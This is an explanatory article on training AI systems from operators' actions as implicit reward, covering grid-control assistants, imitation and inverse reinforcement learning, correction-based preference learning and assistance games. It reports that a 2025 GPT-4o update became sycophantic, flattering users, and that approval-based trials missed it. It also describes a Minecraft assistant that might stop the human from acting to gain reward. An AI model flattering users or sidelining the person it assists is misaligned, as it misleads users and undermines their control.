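# Learning from operators' actions as implicit reward: how it differs from explicit feedback and where it misleads

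## What does it mean to learn from an operator's actions?

Learning from an operator's actions means training an AI system on what people do as they work, without asking them to judge the system. An operator here is anyone who runs or supervises a system and whose decisions take effect in the world, such as a power-grid control room engineer or an air traffic supervisor. An AI assistant working with an operator can store each decision along with the situation the operator faced. Training can then treat these decisions as evidence of what was good to do. Coding assistants can learn this way from the edits that programmers accept, and robots from the moments when a person takes over the controls.

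### The basic terms

The *learner* is the AI system being trained. It learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. To find a good policy, engineers often start with a *reward function*, which assigns a numerical score to actions or outcomes. *Reinforcement learning* is the family of methods that adjust a policy by trial and error, usually in a simulator, to collect as much reward as possible.

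*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes reinforcement learning in the usual notation. At each step the system observes a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a). The best policy has the highest expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting somewhat less than earlier ones. Someone has to write down r first, and Metz, Lindner and colleagues point out that in many real problems this is as hard as solving the problem itself. A grid company, for example, would have to combine the strain on a line, the cost of changing a power station's output and the waste of wind power into a single number, weighted correctly for every kind of day. So designers often have the learner estimate the reward function from people instead.

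One source for that estimate is *explicit feedback*, a rating, comparison, label or comment that a person gives in order to tell the system how well it did. The best-known example is chatbot training, in which people pick the better of two answers. An *implicit signal* is information about what a person wants that the system infers from behaviour with some other purpose. Metz and colleagues cite an older classification that lists facial expressions and speech not directed at the machine as examples of implicit feedback. An operator's *executed action*, what the operator actually did, is also an implicit signal whenever the operator was only trying to get the job done.

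In *imitation learning*, the learner uses no reward function and trains to produce the action that the person took in the same situation. *Inverse reinforcement learning* instead infers a reward function that would explain the person's actions. An imitator has only the person's choices to learn from, whereas an estimated reward function can also score options that the person never faced, provided the estimate is sound.

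### An overloaded line

A transmission line heats up as it carries current. Above a certain temperature, the metal expands so much that the line has to disconnect automatically. The power it carried then moves onto other lines, which may overload too. Preventing this is part of the daily work of a grid control room.

*Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) shows the screen of a prototype assistant for operating a power grid. One panel displays the grid and another the history of events. A third lists alerts: line 7, which joins nodes 5 and 10, is overloaded (112%), and a different line is at risk under the "N-1" rule, a test of whether the grid would survive the loss of any single element. The fourth panel offers two remedies, which the operator may adopt or not: switching substation 5 to a different arrangement, so that the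 current takes other paths, or reducing the output of generator 2 by 3 megawatts. Each comes with indicators of its likely impact.

The operator also has options not shown in the panel, such as limiting consumption or using battery storage. The operator must choose by a deadline that Mussi and colleagues call the "last time to decide", which is the moment by which the remedy must work minus the time the remedy needs. If the line would disconnect in fifteen minutes and a generator needs ten minutes to reduce its output, the operator has five minutes to decide.

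Suppose the log stores the state of the grid, the alerts and proposals on the screen, the time, and what the operator did. When the operator clicks on the switching proposal, the log entry is the same whatever the reason for the click. A learner would most naturally take the click as evidence that switching is better than reducing the generator in similar grid states, which may be correct. But the operator may have thought a battery better than either and seen no time to arrange it, or may have clicked on whatever was at the top of the panel.

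An operator who changes a proposal gives the assistant more information to learn from. If the assistant proposes lowering generator 2 by 3 megawatts and the operator lowers it by 5, the change suggests that the assistant chose the right remedy but the wrong amount. But the operator may have just heard that demand would rise within the hour. In that case, 3 megawatts was right for the recorded situation, and an assistant trained on the correction will learn to overshoot.

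Rejection is harder to interpret. The operator dismisses both proposals and uses the battery, and the learner lowers its scores for both. But grid operators have to keep track of which remedies are available at a given moment. Mussi and colleagues mention the cooldown time before certain equipment can switch again. If substation 5 was still in its cooldown period, switching was a good remedy that was temporarily impossible. Unless the log includes the cooldown, the learner will score switching too low in every similar state from then on.

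An operator may do nothing for several reasons. They may expect the load to fall by itself in a few minutes, in which case waiting is a deliberate decision and possibly an excellent one. They may be busy with another alert, or have phoned a colleague in a neighbouring control centre who will deal with this one. They may also not have noticed the problem. A learner that treats all inaction as a choice to wait will sometimes train on oversights as if they were decisions.

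How much a system can learn from an operator's choice also depends on the design of the screen. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission company. It gives the operator evidence for and against a range of options, rather than a single recommendation to accept or reject. The tool is meant to support the decision, and learning from the choice would be an addition. But a log of these choices would be more informative than a log of yes and no, because picking one option from a range shows that the operator preferred it to several named others, while rejecting a single recommendation shows only that something else seemed preferable.

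### Why designers want the signal

The first advantage of learning from operators' actions is that it gives them no extra work, because the log records those actions anyway. Control-room staff already carry a heavy mental load, spread over many screens and tools, and Mussi and colleagues argue that AI should lighten it. Asking operators to rate each alert would add to that load when they can least spare the attention.

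Records of operators' actions accumulate quickly. Operators in railway control centres, for instance, monitor traffic around the clock and reschedule trains whenever a delay or fault disrupts the timetable. Each decision is a potential training example that comes from a real disruption with real constraints, both of which researchers would have to make up in an experiment.

The third reason is that operators' decisions reflect some knowledge that the learner may not otherwise have. Besides following fixed protocols, grid engineers look for remedies by hand, test them in a simulator and rely heavily on experience, much of which nobody has written down. In the railway case, human controllers may judge an AI's new timetable by operational priorities or facts that the AI system does not have. A learner can in principle benefit from this knowledge by observing their decisions, without anyone spelling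 it out. But decisions that reflect hidden knowledge can also be hard to learn from, as in the cooldown example, where the learner cannot see the fact behind the decision.

### Control rooms and office computers

A European project called the Cockpit and Bidirectional Assistant built the first version of the grid prototype. Another European project, AI4REALNET, which runs from October 2023 to March 2027, is developing it further. "Bidirectional" means that the assistant advises the operator and continuously learns from the operator's decisions. In AI4REALNET's framework, Leyli-abadi and colleagues list eight functions for such an assistant, and they list getting the operator's feedback on its help separately from learning from the operator's actions.

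The partners want the same software to serve railways and air traffic as well as grids. For railways, Mussi and colleagues describe a loop in which controllers and an AI system propose new schedules and check each other's proposals. The air-traffic version would help supervisors decide when to split or merge airspace sectors, and would learn from its logged interactions with the supervisors.

Most of this is still design and simulation. The project's progress report to September 2025, *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* (on CORDIS, the EU's research portal), lists work on both imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning, along with three simulators for testing. Bessa's slide deck about the software, *AINETUS*, scheduled the integration of its components for April 2026, on a virtual machine at the French grid operator RTE. "Imitation" also doesn't always involve a person. In a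 railway example from the same slides, the "expert" is a search algorithm that finds optimal routes, and a second planner adjusts itself to come closer to them. Mussi and colleagues write that real-world examples of people and AI learning from each other remain limited. The overloaded-line example is therefore a realistic plan with a working screen, but there is not yet a body of control-room results for it.

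Meta did this on a far larger scale. In April 2026 it began installing software on its US employees' work computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots. According to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), the purpose was to train agents, AI systems that carry out computer tasks on their own. Meta's models still had trouble with dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, among other things, and an internal memo told staff that they could help "simply by doing their daily work". A spokesperson told Roytburg (2026), in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*, that the models "need real examples of how people actually use" computers.

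An agent could learn two different things from that data. The first is a skill, such as how to open a dropdown menu, and a recording of somebody doing it successfully is close to proof that the method works. The second, more ambitious lesson is where the agent needs to improve. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, wanted the wider effort, which used the recordings as one input, to produce agents that would "automatically see where we felt the need to intervene" and do better next time. An intervention shows that a person was dissatisfied, but not with what, or whether the person was right.

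Employees could not at first opt out of Meta's tracking programme, and more than 1,800 signed a petition against it. Some feared that the software would capture passwords and immigration documents, others that the resulting agents would replace them. In June Meta let staff pause the recording for up to half an hour during sensitive tasks. Later that month it halted the whole programme because sensitive data had been left exposed, according to Stan's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026). An engineer had found that material from the recordings, including private conversations, was accessible across the company. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported that by mid-September the programme was still suspended, though not cancelled, and that Meta had indicated taking part would be optional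 if it returned. The company has not said whether the data trained any model, so the episode offers no evidence on how well the signal works. It does show that collecting the signal can compromise employees' privacy even when it gives them no extra work.

### From "they did it" to "it was right"

Anyone who trains a system on an operator's executed actions infers that the operator thought each action was best, and from this that it was best. The first inference fails when a hurried operator just clicks the first item in the panel. The second fails when a careful operator lacks a fact that would have changed the decision.

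How strongly an operator's action indicates that a proposal is good depends on how likely the operator would have been to do the same thing if the proposal were bad. Suppose 70% of the assistant's proposals are good, and one operator accepts 95% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. This operator's acceptance raises the chance that a proposal is good from 70% to about 92%. A second operator, tired or too trusting, accepts 95% of the good proposals and 90% of the bad ones. This operator's acceptance raises the chance only to about 71%, even though acceptances could look identical in the two operators' logs.

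More entries from the second operator would not help much, because the problem is how that operator chooses. A learner also cannot read the 20% or the 90% off the log, because it would need to know which proposals were bad, and that is what it was supposed to learn from the log. When is an operator's action evidence that the action was right, and what would a learner need to know about the operator, the situation and its own influence on the choice to tell?

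## How does an action differ from explicit feedback?

Asking the operator directly would settle some of these doubts. Suppose the assistant proposes switching substation 5 or reducing generator 2, and the operator clicks on switching. An hour later, the operator fills in a form comparing the same two remedies for line 7 and ticks switching as the better one. The click is an executed action, and the tick is explicit feedback. A learner can draw different conclusions from the two records, even though they look almost the same.

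### Five differences

The operator gives explicit feedback, such as ticking the form, to inform the assistant, but clicks on the panel to relieve the line. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) distinguishes information that people communicate on purpose from information that they "leak" while doing something else. Someone who switches off a robot in a panic only wants to stop it, but a learner can infer that whatever the robot was about to do was very bad. An operator who knows that the assistant learns from clicks may also click partly to teach it, and the log will not show that intention.

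The form also lists the alternatives, so the tick means that switching was better than reducing the generator. The click comes with no such list. Its *choice set*, the options the operator was actually choosing from, may have included a battery or simply waiting, or may have contained only one remedy that was available in time. Jeon and colleagues describe a trade-off. When a person acts freely, the learner benefits from their search through more options than a form could list. But the learner has to infer what those options were, and a wrong inference can lead it to the wrong reward function.

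Filling in a feedback form takes the operator extra time, though control rooms do sometimes collect opinions. Viebahn (2025), for example, documents a user-experience evaluation of GridOptions, the decision-support tool for grid operators. An operator who clicks on a remedy has to deal with the consequences if it is a bad one, and so has more reason to choose carefully than someone filling in a form.

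A log covers only the situations that came up and the remedies that operators tried. If a control room has never lost two lines in the same storm, its log contains no example of how to respond. With explicit feedback, a designer can ask operators about a simulated storm, or about the two remedies that the learner cannot rank. Jeon and colleagues tested a learner that could choose which kind of evidence to request. In their test environments, demonstrations, in which a person performs the task for the learner, were the most informative at first, and comparisons became more useful later, for fine adjustments.

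Comparisons are less useful at the start partly because they only give information about how the two options differ. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, two routes across a room both reach the goal, so a preference for one doesn't show whether the goal matters. Similarly, if both remedies on the form would relieve line 7, the learner can't infer from the tick that overloads are bad, but it can infer this from the operator's click because leaving the line overloaded was one of the alternatives.

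Finally, a click shows that the operator took an action, but not how good the action was. An operator who picks the least harmful of three poor remedies leaves the same log entry as one who picks an excellent remedy. A comparison has the same weakness, but on a ten-point scale the operator could give the poor remedy a 2. The operator can also wait to see whether a remedy worked before rating it, but has to choose the remedy before seeing the result.

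Even a rating depends partly on what the operator expected. Jeon and colleagues point to studies in which people rewarded or punished a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations. An operator who expects little of the assistant may give a mediocre proposal an 8, and the learner usually has no record of those expectations.

### Doing a task and showing it

People act differently when they know somebody is learning from them. Ho, Littman and colleagues measured this in *Showing versus Doing* (2016) with two experiments on small on-screen grids, each with about sixty online participants. In the first, participants moved to one of three goals. Those who had to show a partner which goal was correct took a route that made the goal clear on an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for those who only had to get there.

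In the second experiment, participants crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal. White tiles were always safe, while orange, purple and cyan tiles were each either safe or deducted points. All participants knew which colours were safe. One group crossed the grid only for points, which were worth money. The other group also knew that another person would watch their route and then cross a different grid, and that this person's points would increase the participant's bonus.

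People who were only doing the task took efficient routes. People who were showing it walked over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones would have worked, and looped back over tiles they had already crossed (1.38 revisits on average, against 0.10 for people only doing the task). A detour over purple is much stronger evidence that purple is safe than an efficient route over white tiles. Ho and colleagues then gave the routes to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that people are only doing the task. It still recovered the true rewards more accurately from the routes of people who were showing the task than from those of people only doing it.

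An operator's ordinary work is doing rather than showing, so a learner should expect the less informative kind of evidence. Detours in the experiment carried no penalty, and the two groups earned about the same, but a grid operator can rarely switch a substation just to demonstrate something. Showing also depends, as Ho, Cushman and colleagues put it, on a shared understanding that the person means to convey something by the act. Operators who work for months beside an assistant that learns from them might gradually develop that understanding, and the log would then contain both kinds of action without labels to distinguish them.

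A learner that mistakes an ordinary action for teaching can infer too much from it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that may use the pavement and has to infer whether it may also cross the grass. If the grass is allowed, a person who is just walking is equally likely to take either, while a person who is teaching takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is off limits, then sees someone take the pavement. If it assumes the person was just walking, the probability that the grass is off limits rises to two thirds. If it assumes the person was teaching, it becomes certain that the grass is off limits, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed.

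That certainty has no basis if the person was just walking. Similarly, an assistant in the control room might see an operator reduce generator 2 and conclude that switching is unacceptable, when switching would have worked equally well. The opposite mistake, taking teaching for ordinary work, is milder because the learner only draws a weaker conclusion than it could have.

Milli and Dragan proved that this asymmetry holds in every task where the person and the robot share the same payoff U:

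U(person shows, robot assumes doing) ≥ U(person does, robot assumes doing) ≥ U(person does, robot assumes showing)

The first inequality holds because the proof defines showing as behaviour that works at least as well as doing when the robot assumes doing. The second holds because a robot that assumes doing already responds as well as possible to a person who is doing, so changing its assumption cannot help. A robot that mistakes showing for doing therefore never does worse than one that mistakes doing for showing.

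Milli and Dragan also tested both kinds of learner on the coloured-tile routes, where the learner had to pick the true reward function out of eight. As predicted, it was worse to assume that people were teaching when they were only doing the task than to make the opposite mistake. Unexpectedly, assuming that people were only doing the task worked slightly better even when they were trying to teach, although that difference was not statistically significant. Part of the explanation is that people vary. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of the people in the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the learner that assumed teaching lost about ten percentage points of accuracy, which was not enough to explain the whole result.

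A model that predicts people's behaviour more accurately can still lead to worse inferences about what they want, and Milli and Dragan constructed a case where this happens. An assistant may therefore predict the operator's next click very well but be wrong about the reason for it. Assuming that operators are simply doing their work is the safer default, though it protects only against this one misreading.

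### Faces and brain signals

An operator may frown at a proposal before acting on it. The frown is an implicit signal but not an executed action, because the operator usually doesn't decide to frown and the frown changes nothing on the grid. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether a learner could use such reactions. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi that gained 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock or 5 for hitting a parked car. Their pay depended on the taxi's score. The researchers told them that their reactions were being recorded for research, but not that a machine would learn from those reactions.

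A neural network learned to estimate from the videos which of the three events had just occurred. On recordings held out of training, it ranked the events by value significantly better than chance. People find the task difficult too. When six of the researchers tried it by watching the faces, five beat chance, but only one significantly. In a live trial with ten new viewers, the taxi adjusted its driving to their faces, and in nine of the ten sessions it scored better than a taxi driving at random.

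Random driving is a weak baseline, and the viewers had nothing to do except watch. In a control room, an operator's frown could be about the proposal, the alert that prompted it or a phone call. Cui and colleagues note that even a smile can express satisfaction or frustration, and that reactions may come before an event or some time after it.

Brain signals don't require interpreting a face, but they are also hard to read. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) used a headband that tracks blood flow at the front of the brain with infrared light. They recorded 25 people as they watched or controlled a simulated robot arm and two simple video games. Classifiers that used the signal to judge how well the task was going reached an average F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, with 100% as perfect) of 67%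 for two levels of performance and 46% for three. The signal lags by five to seven seconds, and the classifiers worked much better after some training on the particular person. Santaniello and colleagues had not yet used the signal to train an agent.

An executed action is much easier to tie to a specific event than either of these, because the log records what the operator did, to which equipment and when. Reactions could in principle show how the operator felt about the result, which the log does not record.

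### Adding actions to ratings

A learner can use both actions and ratings. In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined them in a method called PIE ("preference learning from implicit and explicit feedback"). They tested it on a task in which a robot arm passes ingredients to a person assembling a toy pizza. The robot has the recipe but not the person's preferences, such as adding cheese before sauce or keeping no more than one ingredient on the shared table at a time.

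The person can press one of two buttons to mark the robot's last action as acceptable or unacceptable. PIE treats "acceptable" as evidence that the action was better than the robot's other options, and "unacceptable" as evidence that the others were better. It also treats each action the person takes as preferable to the others available to them at that moment. It uses all this to estimate eight numbers that describe the person's preferences.

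The method assumes that the person and the robot each keep to their own job, and that a single set of preferences covers both. If the person puts the cheese on first, the robot infers that it should pass the cheese first. If the roles could change, the person's actions would be harder to interpret, because a person who fetched the cheese might prefer to do that themselves or might have got tired of waiting for the robot.

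The assumption is reasonable as long as the grid assistant only makes proposals, since operators presumably want it to propose what they would do themselves. It is less safe if the assistant acts alone. An operator may be happy to switch a substation after calling a colleague, but not want the assistant to switch it without that call.

Candon and colleagues first ran 100 simulated collaborations of ten pizzas each. The average error (the distance between estimated and true preferences) was 0.25 with buttons alone, 0.24 with actions alone and 0.15 with both. These conditions were favourable because the simulated person pressed a button at every step and chose actions by the same formula that the learner used to interpret them. In further simulations, the error rose when the learner used a wrong estimate of how consistently the person acted on their preferences.

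They then tested the method with 21 people, most of them students, who each made a practice pizza and then three more with a real robot. A second, table-top robot occasionally reminded them to give feedback, because earlier work had found that people may give less as a collaboration goes on.

| Signal used | Error in estimated preferences | Robot's choices that would conflict with them |
|---|---|---|
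| Buttons only | 1.005 | 47% |
| Person's actions only | 0.911 | 33% |
| Both | 0.849 | 36% |

The differences in error were not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and Candon and colleagues advise caution. Using both signals gave the smallest error, but actions alone led to slightly fewer conflicts, which are what a person working with the robot would notice. The study therefore gives some support to the idea that actions contain information that button presses miss, but much less to the idea that adding button presses to actions helps. All the errors were several times larger than in the simulations, although the learner had only three pizzas to learn from instead of ten.

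### When ratings mislead

Ratings have weaknesses too, so they aren't a reliable standard for checking actions. People rate in a hurry, or without seeing everything that matters. A controller whose manager has just bought the assistant may rate it generously. People also tend to like answers that agree with them, which contributed to a well-known failure in 2025.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, and that this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered the new signal useful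 because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also believed that the ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the thumbs data. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, among other things, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem more generally to too much focus on short-term feedback.

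OpenAI did not identify the problem in its tests before the release. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in the trials seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead. The user trials relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model trained partly to earn approval will tend to do well on a test that measures approval, so these trials were poorly suited to revealing that approval was the problem.

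The users who pressed thumbs-up meant to give feedback on a specific answer, so interpreting their ratings takes much less guesswork than interpreting an operator's click. But what people like in the moment can still differ from what is good for them. Grid operators' ratings could have the same problem if they rate proposals highly for matching what they already had in mind.

Operators' actions would offer a partial check on their ratings. If operators give a type of proposal high ratings but rarely carry it out, the ratings may be too high, or the proposals may be good but often arrive too late to use.

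## How is an action turned into a training signal?

Before engineers can use operators' actions to check or replace ratings, they have to decide how a learning algorithm should use each log entry. Suppose line 7 is overloaded, the assistant proposes switching substation 5, and the operator instead reduces generator 2's output by 3 megawatts. An imitation learner becomes more likely to reduce the generator's output next time. Inverse reinforcement learning infers what values would explain the operator's choice. A preference learner ranks the reduction above the proposed switching. An assistant designed for what researchers call an assistance game treats the reduction as evidence of the operator's goal and adjusts its next action accordingly.

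These four methods rest on different assumptions about the operator. Stronger assumptions let a method extract more information from one entry, but they also allow larger errors.

### Copying the action

In the simplest kind of imitation, *behavioural cloning*, a neural network learns to predict the recorded action from the situation. A common loss for each pair of situation and action is

−log π(a | s)

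where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action a in situation s. If the network gives the generator reduction a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61, and at 0.8 it would be 0.22. Training adjusts the network to lower the loss. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the other remedies become less likely overall.

Imitation is common in grid control research. The survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found it in eight of 22 solutions. It can give reinforcement learning a better starting point, but it relies on the recorded action being the right one to copy and on the neural network having the information the operator had. It also treats every other action as wrong, even one that would have worked almost as well.

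Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control*, tried to recover that lost information on a simulated grid with 118 substations and 186 lines. Their "expert" was a program that acted whenever a line exceeded 90% of its capacity. It simulated every available switching action one step ahead and chose the one that gave the lowest load on the most heavily loaded line. Ordinary imitation would keep only the chosen action, but Hassouna and colleagues kept the results for all of them and converted these into scores that add up to 1, so that actions nearly as good as the best one still get some credit and poor ones get almost none. With their settings, an action that leaves the worst line at 85% gets 2.7 times the score of one that leaves it at 86%, and about 22,000 times the score of one that leaves it at 95%.

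An agent trained on these scores performed 17% better than the program that supplied them, and it beat agents trained only on the winning actions. The agent tested the network's suggestions in the simulator before carrying one out, so the network alone did not produce this result. Still, the result shows that a learner can outperform its expert if the data include how the alternatives would have turned out.

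A control-room log doesn't include information about the remedies the operator didn't choose. Engineers could simulate those remedies, but then part of the training signal would come from whatever the simulation measures, such as line loading, rather than from the operator's judgement.

An imitator's errors can also build up. A slightly wrong move may lead it into a situation that the operator would have avoided, so the log has no example to copy and the next error may be larger. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, cloned a policy from 20,000 steps of human driving in a simulator. The policy never reached the destination in tests and covered 16% of the route on average, while the human driver succeeded 95% of the time.

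### Inferring the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning needs a model of how a person's values lead to their choices. The usual one is the *Boltzmann-rational model*, which Jeon and colleagues write as

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · E[r(ψ(c))]) / Σ exp(β · E[r(ψ(c′))])

where the sum in the denominator runs over every option c′ in the choice set C. The left-hand side is the probability that a person with reward function r picks option c. The *grounding function* ψ translates each option into behaviour that the reward function can score, and E takes the average if an option could lead to several behaviours. In short, the probability of a choice is proportional to the exponential of beta times its expected reward.

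The *rationality coefficient*, beta, describes how reliably the person picks the better option. If beta is 0, the person chooses at random, so their actions provide no information about the reward function. The larger beta is, the more often the person picks the best option. As beta approaches infinity, each choice strictly constrains the reward function to score the chosen option at least as high as every other option in the set.

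Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form from a modest assumption, that a person's choices fall short of the best possible reward by a certain amount on average. Many patterns of choice fit that assumption, and the Boltzmann model is the most random of them, so it adds the fewest further assumptions. A larger average shortfall means a smaller beta. Because it assumes so little, the formula is a sensible default for someone about whom nothing else is known, but the derivation is not evidence that people actually choose this way.

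The algorithm uses Bayes' rule to learn from an action. It starts with a probability for each candidate reward function, uses the formula to calculate how likely a person with that reward function would be to take the observed action, multiplies the two, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

### Two generator reductions

Suppose the operator had two options for line 7. Switching substation 5 is cheap but changes the layout of the grid, while reducing generator 2 costs more but leaves the layout alone. The learner starts with a probability of 0.5 for each of two hypotheses, that the operator cares most about a stable layout or that the operator cares most about low cost. Reducing generator 2 is worth 1 more than switching under the first hypothesis and 1 less under the second, and beta is 2.

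The operator reduces the generator. The formula gives the probability of that action under each hypothesis:

P(reduce | stable layout) = e² / (e² + 1) ≈ 0.88

P(reduce | low cost) = 1 / (1 + e²) ≈ 0.12

By Bayes' rule, the probability that the operator cares most about layout becomes

0.5 × 0.88 / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88

A week later the line overloads again, and the operator makes the same choice from the same two options. Starting from 0.88, the same calculation gives

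0.88 × 0.88 / (0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12) ≈ 0.98

Each reduction multiplies the odds in favour of the layout hypothesis by e², or about 7.4. If on a third occasion the operator switched the substation instead, the odds would fall by the same factor and the probability would return to 0.88.

If another line then overloads and the options are a battery and a switching action, the learner can recommend the battery because that also leaves the layout unchanged. But if the operator had another reason for reducing the generator's output, the learner would give bad advice about batteries too.

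### Demonstrations, corrections and the off switch

Jeon and colleagues call any behaviour that fits this formula a *reward-rational choice*. To apply the formula, a designer has to specify what else the person could have done and how each option maps to the robot's behaviour.

| What the person does | Choice set | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a task | Every course of action the person could have shown | That course of action |
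| Pushes a moving robot arm | Every push the person could have given | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Off: the robot stays where it is from then on. Nothing: it completes its plan |

A demonstration is the simplest action to interpret, because it is already an example of the behaviour to score. A push on a robot arm is harder to interpret, because it moves the arm at only one moment. Jeon and colleagues spread the push's effect over the neighbouring parts of the path and keep the two ends fixed. Every push then leads to the same destination, so a correction provides no evidence of whether the destination was right.

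When an operator changes a proposed reduction from 3 megawatts to 5, the designer has to decide whether the change applies to the next five minutes or to the whole evening. The log contains the same number either way, but the two interpretations produce different comparisons and may lead to different reward functions.

Switching a robot off is thus interpreted as a choice to have it stand still rather than carry on with its plan. That interpretation would be wrong on a power grid, because current keeps flowing and line 7 keeps heating up after the operator disables an automatic assistant. "Off" there has to mean whatever the grid does without the assistant, including what the operator does next.

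Jeon and colleagues also point out that someone who switches a robot off has chosen not to correct or instruct it. A learner can apply the same formula to this choice between kinds of response. An operator who edits a proposal presumably thinks it worth saving, while one who disables the assistant may not.

### Ranking the operator's action above the AI's

When an operator overrides a proposal, a learner can assume that the operator's action was better than the proposal without assuming it was the best available. If the operator changes 3 megawatts to 5, then under this assumption 5 was better than 3, but 4 or 6 might have been better still.

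Engineers can train a policy directly on such pairs, without estimating a reward function first. Cai and colleagues use a loss of this form:

−log σ(k · [log π(a⁺ | s) − log π(a⁻ | s)])

Here a⁺ is the person's action, a⁻ is the AI's proposed action and k is a positive constant. The function σ turns any number into a probability. That probability follows the Boltzmann formula for two options, with the logarithms of the policy's probabilities in place of rewards. The loss falls when the policy makes the person's action more likely relative to the AI's.

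Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, tested the weaker reading on 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it moved objects. After training on other corrections with known goals, the learner had to infer where the task's goal lay in a 40-by-60-centimetre area. One version compared the whole corrected path with the whole planned path, giving one pair per correction. Another matched the two paths at 30 points and compared them at each. The error, measured as divergence from the right answer (0 would be perfect), was 0.70 with the first version and 0.07 with the second. The inference worked about as well for people who had contributed no training data.

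So corrections can reveal a goal even if the learner doesn't treat them as ideal behaviour. But Wang did not use the learned values to control a robot, so we don't yet know whether they would reduce the number of corrections people have to make.

Cai and colleagues trained a policy in a driving simulator. Their system predicts where the car will be over the next second if it continues with its current action, and shows this path to a human supervisor, who takes over if it looks dangerous. At each takeover, the system pairs the human's steering and acceleration with the car's and treats the human's as better. It applies this preference to the current situation and to the next few positions on the predicted path, assuming the same correction would help there too.

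Applying the pair further ahead covers more of the dangerous situations the car may get into, but more of the pairs are wrong because the human might have acted differently by then. Cai and colleagues proved a bound on the gap between the policy's performance and the human's that includes the error from both missed situations and wrong pairs. In their driving tests, applying the pair four steps (0.4 seconds) ahead worked best.

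After 10,000 steps of training, about 2,900 of them under human control, the policy reached its destination in 76% of tests, compared with 46% for the best competing method. In another experiment, a trained AI driver took the human's place. The full method, which adds the imitation loss to the loss on pairs, had a success rate of 81%. The rate was 42% with the imitation loss alone and 4% with the loss on pairs alone.

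Training on pairs of actions alone can fail because the loss depends only on the ratio between the two actions' probabilities. A policy can therefore achieve a low loss while giving most of its probability to a third action that nobody recommended. Adding imitation prevents this, but it again requires the stronger assumption that the expert knows the best action and performs it accurately. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes this assumption.

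Pairs also require the operator to disagree with the AI. If the operator accepts the proposal, the executed and proposed actions are the same, and there is nothing to rank unless the screen offered alternatives. Some other methods ignore the pair and penalise the AI whenever the operator takes over.

### Acting while inferring the goal

In an *assistance game*, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The assistant does best by inferring the goal from the person's actions and, in the meantime, helping in ways that suit the likely goals.

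After one generator reduction, the assistant gives the layout hypothesis a probability of 0.88. If the remedy that suits the operator's priority at the next overload has a value of 1 and the other has a value of 0, reducing the generator has an expected value of 0.88 and switching has 0.12. Asking the operator which matters more would guarantee a value of 1, so asking adds at most 0.12, or 0.02 after two reductions. An assistant that solves the game would ask only if this gain exceeds the value lost by interrupting the operator. A pure imitator has no basis for this decision because it keeps no estimate of the goal.

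Until recently, researchers had solved such games only for a handful of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses the building game Minecraft, where a person and an assistant build a house but only the person sees the plan. The building area is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, each block can be one of ten types, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Both players gain a point for each correct move by either of them and lose a point for each wrong one.

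With a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the assistant learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early blocks were wrong and its reward also depended on what the person did. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might then get more reward by placing the blocks itself and preventing the person from acting.

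Their solution, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network takes in the history of both players' moves and estimates four things:

- which of the assistant's actions look promising
- how much reward to expect from here on
- which type of block belongs at each location
- what the person will do next

A search procedure then tries sequences of moves. It uses the network's predictions of the person's replies and averages the reward over the houses that are still plausible. The person's moves affect the assistant's behaviour by changing its estimate of the house. During training, the simulator has access to the true plan, so the network can learn from many simulated games how people's moves relate to their goals.

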